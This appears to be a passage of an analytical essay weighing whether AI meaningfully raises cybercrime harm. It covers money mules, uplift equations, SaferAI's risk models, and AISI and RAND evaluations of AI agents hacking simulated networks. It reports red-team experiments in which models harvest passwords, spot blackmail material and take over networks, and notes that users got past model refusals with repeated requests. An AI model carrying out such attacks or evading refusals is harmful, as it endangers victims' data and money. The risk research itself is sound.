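Collecting the money can be harder than getting in. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, examined the theft of passwords for American consumers' bank accounts. Federal rules limit a customer's liability for such fraud to $50, and many banks refund everything. Florêncio and Herley pointed out that if a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, customers could send it to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks can offer these refunds because they can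 usually reverse the transfers. After thieves took $2 million from one American business, for example, banks reversed $1.8 million of it.

Thieves get around this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and forward it by a method that banks can't reverse. Many mules believe they have a real job working from home. Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires him the other $8,100. The bank later discovers the fraud, refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief still has the $8,100, and the mule has lost that amount. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

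Most mules handle only one transfer, so thieves constantly need new ones. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. They also cite a seller who offered access to accounts worth $10 million for $500, which makes sense only if emptying them is difficult. As more thieves arrive, each can expect to earn less, and banks put more effort into detecting fraud.

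The sceptic has a good case here. If theft is limited by the number of mules (people who move stolen money through their bank accounts), an AI that doubled the supply of stolen passwords would mostly lower their price. A language model could write to thousands of potential mules, but each would still need a bank account in a real name, and banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money.

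But Florêncio and Herley limited their conclusions to American consumers' bank accounts, and criminals have found other ways to get paid. In ransomware attacks, the victim sends the money, often in cryptocurrency, so the attacker doesn't need a mule to make a reversible bank transfer permanent. Herley mentioned ransomware only as a possible strategy, which worked best on people without good backups. By 2025, it was involved in nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's dataset. The shortage of mules therefore limited theft from bank accounts but put no lasting limit on cybercrime as a whole.

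AI may not make ransoms much larger. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports experts' views on how AI would affect the ransoms paid by companies with yearly revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The experts largely agreed that payments depend more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's skill. Some thought AI could raise payments by picking out the most damaging files or working out what a company could afford. Most estimates of the increase were modest, partly because technical skills such as cryptography are of little use in a negotiation. AI could still help criminals collect ransoms of the usual size from more companies.

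Attackers can turn some flaws directly into money. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and a mistake in one can let a stranger withdraw the funds. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic's fellows programme, tested AI agents on simulated copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in total. It found two flaws worth an average of $1,847 each, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw.

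In Herley's terms, attacking every contract on the list was profitable because the agent needed one success in about 1,500 attempts and got one in about 1,400. Two successes are too few to establish a reliable profit rate. The researchers had also selected their targets, using public data to find contracts whose tokens had at least $1,000 available for trading. But the test shows that automated attacks can be profitable even when more than 99.9% of attempts fail, if the attacker can take the money directly. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

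Herley's condition applies only to attackers who want money. States, for example, hold back from destructive attacks for other reasons, and an AI with its own goals might want the computer itself.

### Personal attention for every victim

So far, criminals have usually had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying a few closely. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will let them do both. They start from a simple equation:

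value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The equation explains why attackers prefer popular software. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times easier, so the popular program offers a better return. It also explains why ransomware encrypts everyone's files the same way. A particular victim might pay more to keep one embarrassing message private, but a criminal with thousands of victims has no time to read their messages.

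Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could do that reading, using about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, read each employee's emails and correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague. The model could compare how he wrote to his wife with how he wrote to the colleague, so no single email had to mention the affair. Processing all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars.

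Language models found more than 600 passwords in the emails, with over 95% precision, while a conventional tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% precision. The models cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

Another experiment dealt with break-ins that normally need a programmer's attention. The researchers set up five web servers running different software, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of each, and told it to change the login code to send every user's password to an attacker. The same instructions worked on all five, although the model failed to restart one server, which was needed for the change to take effect. An ordinary script would have needed a separate version for each kind of software.

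To study little-used software, the researchers gave the same model the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed 19, including three of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw, plus the time people spent checking its reports. Carlini and colleagues thought this was still too expensive for criminals. The average reward for reporting this type of flaw was $501, even at companies with millions of users.

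The experiments are good evidence that models could do the work, but they didn't test whether victims would pay. Nobody knows how many people would give in to blackmail by a stranger, or how soon the police and the public would adjust if it became common. In one test, a model navigated a bank's website well enough to order a $500 transfer, at a cost of $3. The researchers noted that the real bank asks for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient, so an attacker would still have had to get past that check.

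The prices are from early 2025, and Carlini and colleagues expected them to fall. They had already found that GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at spotting passwords and cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. More capable models have since made harder searches affordable. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda applies the equation to a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years until Anthropic's Mythos Preview found it in 2026. The search took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000 in total, or about $20 per run. Many criminal groups could afford that, if they had access to such a model.

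Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that security has relied for over a decade on a shortage of skilled attackers, and that AI agents will make neglected systems worth attacking. The agents needn't be reliable, because an attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply needs only a few successes. Their argument is convincing about the cost of breaking in but less so about profit, since they say much less about how attackers would collect money from the new victims.

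AI reduces the human labour needed for attacks, such as researching a target, searching obscure code for flaws and reading stolen files. It does much less to stop banks from reversing payments or to make victims able to pay. A sceptic can therefore reasonably expect criminals' income to grow more slowly than the number of computers they can attack. But harm to victims can grow faster than criminals' income, because a clinic that can't pay a ransom may still lose its records.

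### Systems that skilled attackers keep testing

Some sceptics accept that weak security often survives because attackers leave it alone. One of them, writing on an online forum, doubted that criminals using AI would cause more than $1 trillion of damage a year, but thought that much infrastructure was fairly insecure, largely because few people attack it and the attacks do little damage. Companies have been able to neglect security without much harm, so they should have many easy improvements left to make if attacks get worse. The sceptic thus gives up the second premise and relies on the fifth, that defenders will adjust.

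There is better evidence that other systems' defenses work. Carlini and colleagues observe that exploits for systems such as Apple's iOS and Microsoft Windows are worth the most because so many people use these systems, which are also the best protected. The exploit buyer Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a full set of exploits that takes over an iPhone, and up to $5 million for Android, according to lucavauda. It would have no reason to offer so much if such exploits were easy to find.

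The same probably holds for major cloud services, where a single break-in could expose many organisations' data. Attackers could gain enough to justify months of skilled work, so the fact that these services keep running is evidence of strong defences, not of a lack of profit in attacking them.

The prices charged for ways to break into phones suggest that buyers with enough money can still get in. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that the AI model Mythos Preview reported thousands of previously unknown candidate flaws across major operating systems and browsers, some of them many years old. Even in heavily tested software, some flaws probably stayed hidden only because finding them took so much skilled labour.

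Turning a candidate flaw into a $7 million exploit takes much more work. According to the same paper, many candidates may be useless to attackers, and the price of a complete, dependable set of exploits will not necessarily fall to the cost of running a model. The best-protected systems may therefore remain expensive to attack for longer than software that few people have examined.

Most organisations depend on both kinds. The furniture maker in the earlier ransomware example might keep its email with a large cloud provider and give its managers iPhones, both of which skilled attackers test constantly. It might also run an old stock-control program that a few hundred other firms use and no outsider has examined. The good record of the phones and email service is no evidence that this program is secure, and an attacker needs only one way in.

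## How to measure what AI adds to existing attacks

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that an AI attacker is only as dangerous as the harm it adds to attacks that would happen anyway. That amount depends on how many people attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they then do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack by multiplying these four factors:

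expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 criminals each make 50 attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000. The result is 500 successes and $10 million of harm.

The uplift in a factor is its value with AI divided by its value without AI. AI could increase the number of attackers by helping people who can't write an exploit themselves. It could increase the number of attempts by saving each attacker time, and make each attempt more likely to succeed by finding flaws that people missed. It could increase the harm per success by picking out a victim's most valuable files.

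If AI raises each of the first three factors by 20%, there are 1,200 criminals making 60 attempts each, and 1.2% of the attempts succeed. The harm rises by about 73%, to $17.28 million, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. Someone who studied only one factor would find a 20% increase and might reasonably call it modest.

The factors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose AI instead brings in another 1,000 criminals who succeed half as often as the first 1,000. The average success rate falls from 1% to 0.75%, but total harm rises by half. AI can therefore help attackers even when their average success rate falls.

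The December 2025 report *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* names three kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the change in the number of attackers multiplied by the change in attempts per attacker. Efficacy uplift is the change in the probability of success. Target uplift means attackers can attack larger and better-defended victims, and it has no simple formula because it changes several factors at once.

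According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its danger threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks. Neither figure translates directly into harm, because cheaper or faster attacks matter less where criminals struggle to collect the money.

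### How much room there is for improvement

The possible efficacy uplift depends on attackers' current success rate. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, AI could raise the rate tenfold and 99% of attempts would still fail. If 80% already succeed, AI can raise the rate by a quarter at most, because no rate can exceed 100%. A sceptic who thinks criminals nearly always get in therefore has good reason to expect little efficacy uplift. That reason doesn't apply to the volume of attacks, which has no such ceiling.

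A large relative increase can still add few victims, though. Out of 1,000 attempts, a tenfold increase from one success to ten adds nine victims, while a 25% increase from 800 to 1,000 adds 200. Judging which change matters more also requires knowing the number of attempts and the harm per success.

An attacker has to complete every step of an intrusion, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. An AI can therefore be very good at a step attackers already do well and hardly change the outcome. Suppose an attack has four steps, and attackers who reach a step complete each of the first three 90% of the time but the last only 10% of the time. About 7% of attacks succeed. An AI that made the first step certain would raise this to about 8%, while an AI that raised the last step's success rate to 50% would raise it to about 36%.

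Uplift is also smaller when attackers have alternative routes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the first break-in as achievable through either phishing or a software vulnerability. If phishing works 30% of the time and a vulnerability 10%, an attacker who tries both gets in 37% of the time, assuming the two are independent. If AI doubles the vulnerability success rate to 20%, the attacker gets in 44% of the time. That is an increase of only about a fifth, because phishing would have worked in some of those cases anyway. This is the most defensible form of the sceptic's point about existing attacks, but it holds only for steps where attackers already have a good alternative.

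### Small percentages of a large baseline

Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied their $500 billion estimate of yearly cybercrime damage by three hypothetical amounts of uplift:

| Rise in damage due to AI | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| 20% | $100 billion |
| 2% | $10 billion |
| 0.2% | $1 billion |

A 2% rise in the cost of cybercrime would be hard to notice, but it would add about as much each year as the highest estimates for the whole WannaCry outbreak. If AI makes existing crime slightly more efficient, the added harm is larger when there is more crime to begin with, which counts against the sceptic's view that constant attacks are a reason for calm. The same 2% rise would add only $100 million if cybercrime cost $5 billion.

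This reasoning assumes that AI's effect is proportional to the baseline. If AI enabled a fixed number of new attacks, the amount of existing crime would make no difference to what AI adds. If something other than attackers' skill limits a crime, as the supply of money mules limits theft from bank accounts, the percentage AI adds could be close to zero. The $10 billion is also only about a hundredth of a percent of world GDP. A sceptic can fairly cite that against predictions of collapse, but it doesn't help decide whether avoiding $10 billion of losses justifies safeguards.

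The baseline is also very uncertain. The GovAI team's estimates of the cost of cybercrime range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To add $100 billion, AI would have to double cybercrime if the lowest figure is right, but raise it by only 10% if the highest is. About $100 billion of the central estimate is spending on prevention, which might not grow in step with attacks. Excluding that spending, a 20% rise would add $80 billion instead of $100 billion.

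Lukosiute and colleagues chose these amounts partly because companies and lawmakers use similar ones. OpenAI's framework describes catastrophic harm in terms of hundreds of billions of dollars, and California's advanced AI law, SB 53, uses $1 billion. But as Anterola and colleagues point out, the Californian figure applies to a single incident, so an extra billion dollars in losses spread over many small frauds would not reach it.

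Lukosiute and colleagues left open how large the uplift is. Anterola and colleagues used their own assumptions to estimate it. They calculated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it through a public service, would add $67.9 billion a year, or about 14% of the baseline. Nearly three-quarters of the increase would come from low-skilled crime such as phishing and common malware. This estimate excludes any benefit defenders would get from AI. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added low-skilled crime, the increase would fall to $30.7 billion.

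The figure is only illustrative, as Anterola and colleagues say themselves. They chose the starting values for each kind of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they supplied the probabilities and attack volumes themselves. The exercise is more useful for showing which assumptions matter, since the estimate falls by more than half if defenders get better at stopping ordinary phishing and malware.

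### Why total damage would not reveal the change

Lukosiute and colleagues think the figures on losses are too poor for us to measure what AI adds by waiting to see whether losses rise. Many victims never report crimes, definitions change, and countries count differently. The choice between 30% and 14% in their calculation of individuals' losses, described earlier, changes the total by about $240 billion, 24 times the effect of a 2% uplift.

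Even perfect figures on losses would not show what the losses would have been without AI. If AI raised losses by 10% while arrests and better backups lowered them by about as much, the total would stay flat even though AI had caused a great deal of harm. Criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, was known for both encrypting and stealing files, but now often only steals them.

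Large effects are easier to detect. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly estimates showed none, researchers would have good reason to review the model. The absence of an obvious jump is therefore decent evidence against enormous uplift so far, but it provides almost no help in distinguishing an uplift of 0% from one of 2% or 10%.

Lukosiute and colleagues propose tracking more specific signs across a set of attacks that covers the main kinds of cybercrime, with each attack weighted by the damage it does. Researchers would look for AI-written code in malicious software, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the workforce of fraud operations. A standing panel of specialists would use this evidence to judge whether uplift had passed some level, such as 20% for a given crime.

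Such signs are better evidence that criminals use AI than of how much harm it adds. Some are also ambiguous. The United Nations estimates that about 220,000 people in Myanmar and Cambodia may be held in compounds and forced to run online scams. Gangs might want fewer of these workers if AI could do the work more cheaply, or more of them if AI made each one more productive, so researchers could not tell how large AI's effect is from the number of workers alone.

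### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate uplift without waiting for damage figures. Murray and colleagues set out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of attack. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of victim and a way of attacking.
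2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and break the probability of success into the steps that the attacker must complete.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of an AI's ability, such as its score on a hacking test.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range of yearly damage.

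For the second step, the SaferAI team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories, such as gaining access and moving between machines. The team took its baseline mostly from incident statistics for the previous two or three years, before many criminals used AI. Good data were scarce, partly because attackers and victims publish little about failed attacks.

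The team measured AI ability with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies paid rewards. The experts considered an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They estimated, for example, how many criminals would attempt a given attack with its help, or how often those criminals would complete a given step.

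Nine cybersecurity specialists answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their reasons and answered again. A full set took 50 estimates per person, so for the other eight scenarios the team instructed copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

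To combine the estimates, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible damage. The results below compare the baseline to the harm expected with the best AI of late 2025. Skill levels run from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most important operations of the most capable states).

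| Skill | Attack | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and impersonation by email | Higher (largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing access to networks and selling it | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
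| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

The simulated experts thought that current AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims, which explains the large rise for phishing. They expected AI tools to hinder a top espionage team more than help it, and had similar doubts about AI's effect on the ransoms that large companies pay.

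Some of the apparent fall comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the SaferAI team calculated an average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.5 million to $10 million, which gives an average of about $2.4 million. If a simulated expert keeps that best guess but narrows the range to $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the average drops to $1 million. Expected harm more than halves, even though the expert's best guess for a typical attack has not changed. The simulated experts often narrowed their ranges, so the two falls are weak evidence that AI would hinder anyone.

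No single factor accounted for most of the change across the nine scenarios. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the success rate or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. This partly supports the sceptic's fourth premise, since attackers who have already automated their attempts gain less from further automation. But the other three factors could still rise, and the premise is no reason to think they won't.

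There was little sign that AI would help ransomware gangs move from small companies to large ones. The estimated number of gangs attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones barely changed.

The human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware against a small company. The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied to get total harm. If one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of another's, the first expert's total is an eighth of the second's. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

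The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, and another apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size. Eight of the nine results rest on simulated experts, who were more cautious than the human experts in the only available comparison, and the humans were unsure themselves. The SaferAI team advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

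A critic of the models argued in an online discussion that it would be better to ask experts directly about total damage, because multiplying separate factors leaves out how they affect one another. Many criminals would take up an attack that became very profitable, and victims would spend more on defense as their losses grew. The easiest victims may also have been robbed already. Members of the SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question might lead each expert to imagine a different attack. They accepted that holding defenses fixed was a serious drawback.

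The critic is probably right about the total. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the result, multiplying the estimates for each step hides their disagreement. But defenders need to know which step AI helps with most, and a single overall guess would not show them.

The models also assume that attackers can use the AI without safeguards. The late-2025 systems they describe are already out of date. By July 2026, the best AI systems solved about 93% of Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues. The SaferAI estimates were substantially higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

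### Choosing what to compare with

SaferAI compared attackers who have AI with the same attackers without it, but other comparisons are possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues helped bring the idea of marginal risk into AI policy with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about models that anyone can download and run. They asked researchers who warn of misuse to describe the threat, existing risk and existing defenses, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined left some of this out.

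When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to automated searches for vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk from open models to be low because attackers already had tools for this and there was no known case of criminals successfully using an open model for it. Their judgment was reasonable given the evidence in early 2024, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the offense-defense balance would not change dramatically. We can't use their judgment to determine what the much stronger models of 2026 add.

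How much AI adds also depends on which attackers it is compared with. Suppose 10 state teams and 1,000 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. Half of the state teams' attempts succeed, for a total of 50, and 1% of the criminals' attempts succeed, for a total of 100. If everyone then gets an AI whose attacks succeed 10% of the time, the state teams gain nothing because they already succeed more often, but the criminals' successes rise from 100 to 1,000.

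Participants in the 2014 debate used the NSA as a yardstick. Comparing an AI with the best state teams helps to show whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, but not how much harm follows when many more people can carry out an old kind. This AI would appear to add nothing by that standard, because it can't do anything that people couldn't do before. Ordinary criminals are the better comparison for measuring the added harm, because they carry out most attacks.

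*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's framework used a stricter test, counting a model as a critical risk only if an attack would not occur without that particular model. Few models would meet that test once a rival had released a similar one.

By October 2025, at least six companies had safety frameworks that referred in some way to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. Suppose criminals' attacks succeed 1% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with an AI they already have, and a company releases one that succeeds 11% of the time. The new AI raises the success rate by a tenth compared with the existing AI, and elevenfold compared with no AI. The first comparison helps a company judge what its own release would change, and the second shows what AI as a whole has changed.

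Even the first figure can understate the effect of a release. Williams and colleagues point out that a second dangerous model leaves misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the first, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. Criminals might not know which model is most useful to them, and one model might be strong where the other is weak.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model may look safe next to its predecessors while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. If ten models in a row each raised harm by 5% over the one before, total harm would be 63% higher. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline from before modern AI avoids this problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that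 fixed standards are more consistent, but cautions that they could restrict a developer's work because of what other developers do.

The sceptical argument is about AI hacking in general, so it should be tested against a baseline without AI. Finding that the newest model adds little to last year's would show only that last year's model was already useful to attackers. But the baseline without AI becomes harder to estimate as more criminals use AI. SaferAI could use statistics from a time when few criminals did, but later researchers will have to guess what crime would have looked like without it.

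## How much AI helps attackers in controlled tests

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that an AI adds little because attackers already automate their work cheaply. Crime statistics are a poor test of this, but researchers can withhold the AI from half of the participants in an experiment, or let an AI attack a practice network by itself and measure how far it gets. A 2025 trial of people using AI found that it helped them little. Tests in 2026 of AI agents working alone had much more striking results.

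### People with a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three attack chains, which tested their skills in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Only half of them had AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

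Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Most of the trial's estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

A trial of this size can't measure a moderate effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without. If 48% of the novices with AI finished and 30% of those without it did, the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be about 21 points. The true effect could then be anywhere from slightly negative to almost 40 points, so the result would fit both the sceptic's view and a large increase in the number of capable criminals.

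The harder chains are more informative. If AI had enabled even a fifth of its users to finish one, about 15 people in the AI group would have done so, and the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. The absence of such a result is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not make ordinary people skilled intruders within a working day.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task. Of the four factors in the previous section, such help would mainly increase the number of people who try to attack, and would do less for their chance of completing the last steps.

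Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because AI may have changed who finished. If it helped some slow participants complete a challenge they would otherwise have abandoned, the comparison understates how much time it saved everyone else.

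The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models that sometimes refused requests, and someone using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

The models in RAND's trial were out of date by the time it was published in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The human participants in RAND's trial had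 mostly failed the harder challenges after eight hours with a chatbot.

The rerun used newer models than the trial, and they did the work themselves instead of advising a person who had to understand the advice and type the commands. The rerun doesn't show how much each change mattered, and it had no group of novices using Claude Code. But a novice who can install Claude Code and paste in a simple request should do about as well as the researchers. That would raise novices' success rate on the harder chains from almost zero to almost 100%.

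Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. If a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, the next one might therefore be cheaper for the attacker.

### Agents that attack a whole network

The RAND challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker has to find a hidden piece of text in a vulnerable system. AISI built a more realistic test called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

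Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it used more tokens, up to that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more computation.

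With 3 successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Small improvements in reliability at each step can also greatly raise the success rate of a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each step 96% of the time would finish about 27% of attacks, and one that completed each step 99% of the time would finish about 72%.

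Later models did improve:

| Model | Results published (2026) | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the July tests, so those results may overstate what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

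The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The earlier version had never finished it, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than the industrial part.

AISI also tracks progress with shorter, self-contained tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then works out the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or roughly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, though each would take an expert at least eight hours, so AISI could no longer measure the model's limit.

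Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder, used 291 tasks and found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The length of task a model could handle also depended heavily on how many tokens it could use. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Tests with a low token limit can therefore make a model look much weaker than it would be for an attacker who lets it use more.

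AISI's newest simulations include some of the protections that The Last Ones lacked. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three of these simulations. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Mythos 5 was among the best models of June 2026. One simulation, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, such as running antivirus software on every machine and switching off weaker login methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished the hardest of the three simulations.

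With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 2 is not meaningful. More importantly, both models sometimes got past the basic protections that security agencies recommend. In April, AISI could conclude only that Mythos Preview was able to take over small, weakly defended networks.

All of these networks are artificial, and their designers planted the flaws. The security company Irregular instead uses current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws, in a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, written after tests in cooperation with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. In a separate set of multi-stage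 attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days along the way. One, in a widely used database system, let it run commands on the server. Another was in a browser component, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

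OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" category for hacking, which it defines as being able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. Irregular's conclusion is more limited, since it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both can be true if many well-protected systems aren't fully hardened, which is likely. Either way, criminals' existing automation can't find new flaws.

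### What a successful attack costs

Marcus Hutchins draws a more reassuring lesson from AISI's April test. In his September essay for MalwareTech, he points out that Mythos Preview failed 70% of the time on a deliberately vulnerable network that nobody was defending. He puts the cost of 100 million tokens at $2,500 to $12,500, depending on what share of them the model writes, because written tokens cost more than those it reads. At 3 successes in 10 attempts, each success costs about $8,000 to $42,000. He argues that a criminal could easily hire several human operators for that money.

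If an expert needs 20 hours to take over the same network, $8,000 is $400 an hour and $42,000 is $2,100 an hour. If these prices are right, Hutchins has a strong case, because many capable people would do the work for less.

But Hutchins's estimate is probably too high. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. That is less than $1 per million tokens, while his lowest figure implies $25. Much of the gap is probably because an agent rereads most of its earlier work before each new action, and AI companies usually give a large discount on text that a model has already processed.

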